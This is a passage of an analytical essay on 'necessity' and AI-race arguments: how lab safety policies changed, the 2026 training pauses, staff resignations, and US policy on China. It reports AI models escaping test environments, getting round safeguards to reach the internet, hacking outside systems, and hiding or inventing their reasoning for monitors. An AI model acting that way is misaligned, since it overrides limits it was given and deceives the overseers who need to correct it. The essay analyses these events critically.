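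Under its clause, OpenAI would make a change only after rigorously confirming that the risks had shifted, acknowledging the change publicly and checking that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

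The clause makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If a competitor has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, a terrorist can use that one, so a second unguarded model adds less risk than the first. But a second misaligned system can escape human control whether or not the first one has, so a company's carelessness is no less dangerous when a competitor is also careless.

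Anthropic changed its policy the most. It originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and responsible companies would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

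The two standards are far apart on computer security. The industry recommendation is to protect against theft even by well-resourced attackers once AI can fully automate the work of Anthropic's researchers or roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. That would probably mean level four on the five-level security scale on which AI companies had reached level two or three. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but no promise to reach level four by then. This threshold may be close. The monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, although that may not be the same measure as the pace of AI progress.

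The revision also changed what happens when Anthropic is unsure about its competitors. Under the 2024 policy, it kept the strict standard unless it had grounds to think a competitor had fallen short. Now it commits to that standard only if it is confident that competitors are meeting it. Companies can rarely be that confident, since they cannot see inside each other's laboratories. In a trust game, weakening a public promise gives competitors less reason to expect restraint.

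Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. Anthropic can answer that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that a modest promise it will keep is better than an ambitious one it would abandon under pressure. It also clarified in an April update that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. But a company can do that without any policy, and competitors can't rely on it to pause.

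Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, too, was rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face attack. The company had found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

Shortly before Anthropic dropped its pledge, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Within nine months of Anthropic dropping the pledge, both Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed some of their work without such help.

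| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some frontier training | A model had escaped its isolated test environment |
| September | Anthropic | Committed alone to embedded evaluators | Outsiders need to be able to verify safety promises |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | A model had got round safeguards to reach the internet |
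| 28 September | OpenAI | Delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not meet its safety standard |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Disclosed a delay to its next model and other limits | It wanted time for security and alignment work |

OpenAI acted first, pausing training for 11 days without waiting for an agreement with rival companies. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it had also shifted resources towards safety in August. Early in September, Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. The delayed model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had become more persistent at completing tasks,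 and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic's delay was longer. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei stressed no security incident had prompted it. Under an experimental policy, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety work during that time. Parekh adds that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

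These decisions disprove the claim that no company can slow down by itself, but not the more careful claim that no company can slow down for long. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead, and 11 days about an eighth. In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. No company has come close to delaying that long on its own.

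He also explained why he had not favoured slowing down in 2023, when campaigners first proposed a pause. Models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from today's models. This is close to Bostrom's argument for pausing late. It also makes the shortness of the actual pauses a bigger problem, because time to study models is more valuable now than it was then.

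Amodei's proposals give a rough idea of what he thinks competition prevents. He wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. He describes Anthropic's steps as experiments, so the company can abandon them if they prove too expensive.

The evidence is mixed on how much slowing down hurts a company. Both companies have acknowledged that it hurts them competitively, but Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced his measures. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors thought the delay would ruin the company. OpenAI's circumstances may also have made its pause less harmful than usual. Siddiqui reports that it was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

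The pauses were too brief to test Anthropic's prediction that careless developers would take over. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reports an encouraging sign: Musk, Altman and Hassabis all quickly endorsed Amodei's September proposal. It is also encouraging that OpenAI paused before Anthropic, which Karpf had described as winning the race. If OpenAI's example made Anthropic's delay easier, a company can influence the leader without being the leader itself.

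Anthropic's embedded evaluators are weaker evidence, because letting outsiders inspect the work does not slow it down. The evaluators could make later pauses easier to sustain, since a competitor is more likely to hold back if an independent party can confirm that Anthropic is also holding back.

### Objections from critics and staff

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed they had to build superintelligence themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's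 *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon shares Anthropic's main worry, that AI is extremely dangerous, but disputes that the company has ruled out the alternatives. He argues that trying to solve alignment at top speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He thinks the Hugging Face attack made agreements between American companies more achievable, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. He also objects to a private company taking such a gamble for everyone else.

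Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown. This partly supports Coxon's view, since it suggests that a better path was at least worth trying. But an agreement would still require competitors to accept it and some way to check that they comply, and Coxon did not show that one would work.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. In a post reproduced by Smith, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His position is consistent if he thinks the company's absence would make things worse, but it means that even the people who run safety research at the most careful developer are choosing between dangers when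 they join.

Karpf criticizes Amodei's proposed remedies. Amodei offers bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Karpf notes that supervisors have power because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may end up like the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. They may also hope for jobs at Anthropic that pay several times their salaries. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way.

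Amodei has since partly answered this objection by calling for a law that would require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Karpf's worry about independence still applies until such a law passes, but a rule may be good even if it suits Anthropic.

In November, Mills (2026) reported more staff doubts in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, because the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

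Anonymous sources may not represent the whole workforce, and people with serious worries are more likely to talk to a reporter. But their account matters because the case for a careful leader assumes that the leader can turn its concern into safer systems. If its models are as hard to control as everyone else's, its good intentions reduce the risk much less than Amodei hopes.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That admission matters because some insiders see restricting the best models to the companies' own use as a solution. A misaligned model can do great damage while it helps to build its successor. Keeping the best models internal would also make it harder for outsiders to see which safety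 practices worked, and the race to the top depends on competitors and the public seeing them.

### What would make Anthropic stop

One of Amodei's three reasons for continuing is that he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". It is difficult to say what evidence would meet this condition, so the promise may be weaker than it sounds.

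An accident can show that a particular system was unsafe without showing that no safe system is possible, so a developer can always hope that the next one will be better. Amodei decided to slow down because of the Hugging Face attack, but he did not take it as a reason to stop. Hubinger's doubts don't meet the condition either, because Anthropic can lack a plan for aligning superintelligence today and still find one later. Taken literally, the promise may be impossible for any test result to trigger.

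OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, offers a more usable rule. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. Under this rule, developers would stop if they could not show that continuing was safe enough, without anyone having to prove that safety was impossible. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and a company that writes and judges its own safety case can still be too lenient.

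Amodei could make his condition testable by naming results in advance. One such result would be good evidence that models behave well only when they know somebody is watching. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a harmless version for the people monitoring them. If embedded evaluators confirmed this and nobody could correct for it, passing a safety test would mean very little. Another result would be a fault that came back worse in each new generation of models despite attempts to remove it. He could also say what he expects researchers to achieve in the extra year or two he wants, so that failure would count against his belief.

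Even with a clear test of whether safe AI is possible, a company could use the argument about rivals to justify building very dangerous systems. If it put its own risk of causing a catastrophe at 30% and its competitors' at 40%, it could still conclude that the world would be better off if it built transformative AI first. It could reason the same way at 60% and 70%. Comparing itself with competitors gives a company no point at which to stop, so it also needs an upper limit on the risk it will accept, whatever they do. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of other developers, but it gave up that commitment in February.

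## How necessity claims shape laws and diplomacy

A government could set the same upper limit on AI risk for every company, so that none could use a less careful rival as an excuse. But American officials have their own version of the argument about rivals, which they have applied since early 2025 to copyright, state laws, data centres and the speed of AI development.

### Copyright and China

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) sent a submission warning that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. One of its requests concerned fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on any data they like while American companies lose fair use.

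That conclusion needs three premises: that Chinese developers will ignore copyright, that American companies can't get the same material any other way, and that the missing data would decide the race. The first is plausible. OpenAI also reasonably argued that American rules do little to protect authors if Chinese companies use their books anyway. But it offered no evidence for the other two premises and did not discuss paying for licences.

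Its example of the Chinese threat was DeepSeek's R1, a model it considered at best equal to several American ones. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had been lobbying for before anyone had heard of the company. The policies may still be good, but DeepSeek can't have been the original reason for them.

A federal judge examined a similar argument that June, in a case that 13 authors had brought against Meta for training its models on pirated copies of their books. In its *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. The judge wrote that if the books are as necessary as the companies maintain, the companies will find a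 way to pay for them. A company that loses a fair use case usually has to buy a licence, and must stop using the work only if it can't or won't buy one.

Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. That is 3–5% of the revenue it expected from generative AI in 2025, and about 0.02% of the lowest figure in its ten-year forecast. Licensing was difficult in practice, however, because individual authors usually hold the relevant rights and no organisation licenses them collectively. Meta also won the case, because the authors had presented no evidence for what the judge considered their best argument, that AI-written books would flood their market. Another judge in the same court had dismissed that argument two days earlier.

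The ruling did not consider China. Licence fees could in principle slow American companies enough to matter, but Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books and still led the commercial race a year afterwards.

OpenAI's claim of necessity won the president's support but did not change the law. The White House's Action Plan, published in July 2025, did not mention fair use. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* calls this a "surprising snub" to the industry, while the International Center for Law & Economics (2025) suggests that the president may lack the authority to settle the matter. On the day the plan was published, Trump said it was "not do-able" to pay for everything used in training and added that "China's not doing it", according to TheWrap's *Trump Says It Is ‘Not Do-able’ for AI Companies to Pay*. In March 2026 the White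 House told Congress to leave the fair use question to the courts.

### Overriding state laws

OpenAI's submission also asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state regulation. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, reported the two requests together because both relied on competition with China. States had introduced 781 AI bills that year. OpenAI argued that the bills would burden American companies but not Chinese ones, because states can enforce their laws more easily against domestic companies.

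Loeb & Loeb's *What To Know About "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) describes the plan's aim as "global AI dominance". The International Center for Law & Economics calls the belief that AI is essential to American dominance the plan's "animating assumption". Such an assumption can justify almost any measure that helps the industry, but it doesn't show how much harm a particular state law would do.

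On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump tried again to override state laws with an executive order in December, which led to the legislative recommendations the White House issued on 20 March 2026. They cover seven policy areas and would override certain state laws, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the request to override those that "impose undue burdens". The recommendations' stated purpose is to win "the AI race", according to Jenner & Block's *Takeaways From The White House’s Framework For Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

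There is a sensible case for a single national standard, since 50 different sets of rules could cost companies a lot for little extra safety. But a count of bills is poor evidence of that cost, because most bills never become law. OpenAI named only one bill, California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the previous September. Some of the laws that did pass, including those in California and New York, drew on safety frameworks that the leading companies had already written for themselves, so complying with them probably costs these companies little. To support the claim about China, an advocate would have to identify a state law that had delayed an American model and estimate the delay.

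### The dispute of September 2026

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has made the strongest claims of any senior official. In June 2026 he said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was saying that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

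Taken literally, this means a Chinese lead would be as bad as extinction. In the simple racing game, a government that believed this would race despite almost any risk of losing control. Bessent did not say how large a lead he meant or why the United States couldn't recover from it. Trump has used similar warnings about the country's survival in arguments over local permits for data centres, although the people who want to restrict construction mostly complain about electricity bills, water and noise.

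Four days after Bessent's remarks, Amodei called for a slower pace. House Speaker Mike Johnson objected on CNN that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Trump declared that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 15 September Johnson ruled out a moratorium, saying the United States would lose its edge to China. He added that companies could regulate themselves and that "if they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

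Those two positions are hard to combine. A slowdown of a given length reduces the lead over China by the same amount whether companies choose it or the government requires it. If Johnson accepts a voluntary slowdown, he is really objecting to government control, and China is not the reason. He was also answering a stronger proposal than the one under discussion, since Amodei opposes a full pause.

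None of the three officials estimated how many months of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. Parrack's figures suggest that it could spare some. Other estimates may be less favourable, but the decision required some estimate.

### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

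Officials had treated a moratorium and full speed as the only options, so the accord adds checks but does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That report is a reason to doubt that companies can police themselves, though outside auditors might have taken the warnings more seriously.

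The accord has since become more specific. In December the White House said that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. The accord also mentions possible future laws. Without them, a company that failed an audit would face little penalty beyond embarrassment.

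### One premise, opposite policies

Nearly everyone in the September dispute agreed that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but they did not agree on policy. In his essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Amodei called such a lead a "grave danger for the United States and the world".

| Policy | Who has defended it by citing China | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of copyrighted training data | OpenAI, Trump | American companies can't buy the data they need |
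| Fewer state laws | OpenAI, the White House | State laws cost a significant part of the lead |
| Tighter export controls | OpenAI, Amodei | China can't make, smuggle or rent enough chips |
| More open American models | Bessent | Wide adoption matters more than keeping models secret |
| A slower pace among democracies | Amodei | Controls on chips and copying keep China behind |
| No government slowdown | Johnson, Trump | Even a modest slowdown would lose the lead |

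Some of these policies work against each other. Bessent told Congress in September that the United States needed more open-source models because Chinese companies were copying its closed ones (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Leavy (2026) makes the fullest case for that approach in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He argues that a country can win either by producing the open model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks China is already winning on open models, since people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months.

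Leavy is right that influence depends partly on whose models people use. But a country that publishes its best model also gives it to China, which then has no need to copy or steal it. The United States could publish somewhat weaker models and keep the strongest ones closed, which would gain influence without giving China its best work. An official who says only that America must beat China has not addressed which models to publish.

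In its submission, OpenAI proposed fewer rules at home and more controls abroad. It wanted strict limits on chip exports to China and a global ban on Chinese AI hardware such as Huawei's, but no caps on how much computing power friendly countries could buy. It described those countries partly as a "total addressable market", a sales term for everyone who might buy a product. The policy might well be good for American security, but it would also be good for OpenAI's sales, which is a reason to examine its premises more carefully.

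### How Chinese experts read the debate

In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, Chinese experts argue that both sides of the American dispute over slowing down AI want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies call for a slowdown when staying ahead gets harder, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade ministry institute, said Americans assume that others would treat them as they would treat others.

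China's foreign ministry called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Such public statements suit Beijing, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe in private. Ma's prediction also failed within days, when OpenAI briefly paused its most advanced training.

The suspicion is still understandable. In his September essay, Amodei asked the United States to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Those measures might make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they also give Beijing reason to see a slowdown as a way to preserve an American lead. In a trust game, each country needs to believe that the other's restraint is genuine. American officials who describe AI as a contest with one winner make that harder, and so do Chinese officials who dismiss every safety concern as a tactic.

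### The incident hotline

Despite this rhetoric, the two governments have begun to cooperate. On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The talks left out chip export controls. Trump and Xi agreed to the system at the White House later that month, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They probably agreed only in principle, because in early October Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the proposal as forthcoming.

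By November, Bessent was also planning for the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) makes clear that there was no commitment to slow down. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

The official who had said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away was soon negotiating with China over another concern. The hotline shows that both governments see some AI dangers as shared and will cooperate when neither falls behind as a result, but it isn't evidence that either would accept a limit on its own AI development.

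The hotline might still help indirectly, because prompt reports of accidents could make both governments more worried about losing control and show each that the other is worried too. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, is a hopeful precedent. They signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, though negotiations had begun years earlier and the hotline did not produce the treaty.

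### Shifting the burden of proof

People who say that America must stay ahead usually expect their opponents to show that slowing down is safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried to reverse this burden of proof with its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

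When the evidence is poor, whoever bears the burden of proof will probably lose. One reason to put that burden on developers is that they would be imposing a risk of death on people who had not agreed to it. Bostrom would reply that a prohibition would also lead to deaths, since people would go on dying of old age while scientists tried to reach a consensus.

The public seems to favour the statement's approach. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported this. In 2023, about 60% backed the institute's earlier call for a six-month pause. These figures weaken any claim that the public demands a race, but they don't show what Americans would want if China refused to stop, which is the situation Johnson and Bessent have in mind.

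The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made that objection when it argued that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Alibaba's plan to spend $53 billion, which it presented as spending toward superintelligence. The objection is reasonable if the United States would be acting alone. The Alibaba example is weaker, because that money was for AI and cloud computing in general.

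In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The article says the bill's definitions would cover systems people already use. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

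Supporters of a ban on superintelligence also make a necessity claim, that catastrophe is likely unless governments forbid it. This claim needs the same four premises. The first concerns the baseline risk, which here comes from AI itself, and serious estimates of it vary widely. Second, the ban must work, and an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Third, lesser measures, such as mandatory safety cases or a slower pace, must be insufficient. Fourth, the ban must remove more risk than it adds through delayed cures, secret projects or a Chinese lead.

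An international ban would meet the second condition much better than the Act alone. Both proposals would also be stronger with clearer criteria for ending the prohibition. "Broad scientific consensus" has no agreed measure, and a few determined dissenters could keep a prohibition in place indefinitely. Supporters could say in advance what test results, or what share of qualified researchers in agreement, would be enough to lift it.

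### Research on race rhetoric

Some researchers study how the story of an AI race itself shapes events. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) challenges the belief that China is already racing the United States to superintelligence. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), written with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, treats technology companies and their leaders as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues cite *When the Chips Are Down* as evidence that the story has taken hold in the United States. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who in August 2026 called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

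The history of the Action Plan partly supports this account. OpenAI warned of a Chinese victory in March 2025, and the White House published a plan for winning the race in July. But OpenAI's submission opened by quoting an executive order from January, in which Trump had already made "global dominance" national policy. The company was at least partly telling officials what they wanted to hear. It also did not get the statement on fair use it wanted, so its influence was limited.

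There is less evidence on whether such language changes public opinion. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults, published as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Some participants read that the United States should invest more to stay ahead of China, and others read about the dangers of an arms race. The first message had little effect, while the second reduced support for more spending on military AI. The experiment did not cover regulation and took place years before most Americans had used a chatbot, but it gives some reason to doubt that race language persuades the public as easily as it seems to persuade officials.

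### Questions for officials

An official who hears that a policy is necessary could ask:

- **How large a lead would be disastrous, and how soon?** Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" needs a number of months and an explanation of why the United States could not catch up.
- **How much of the lead would this rule cost?** Companies that want to override a state law should be able to name a model that it delayed.
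- **Could you pay for what you need?** The judge in Meta's case asked, in effect, whether copyright would stop AI or only make it more expensive.
- **Did you want this policy before the danger appeared?** OpenAI and Meta were already lobbying for theirs when DeepSeek became famous.
- **Does your objection also apply to what you would allow?** Johnson opposed a moratorium because of China but had no objection if companies slowed down by themselves.
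- **Which other policies would the same danger justify?** Fear of China has led Bessent to favour more open models and Amodei to favour tighter control of them.
- **What will the rival think we are doing?** Chinese experts saw a safety proposal that came with chip controls as an attempt to hold their country back.
- **Who will check, and what happens after a failure?** The White House accord provides for auditors but has no stated penalty.
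- **What evidence would end the policy?** Supporters of a ban on superintelligence should have to answer this as precisely as supporters of a race.
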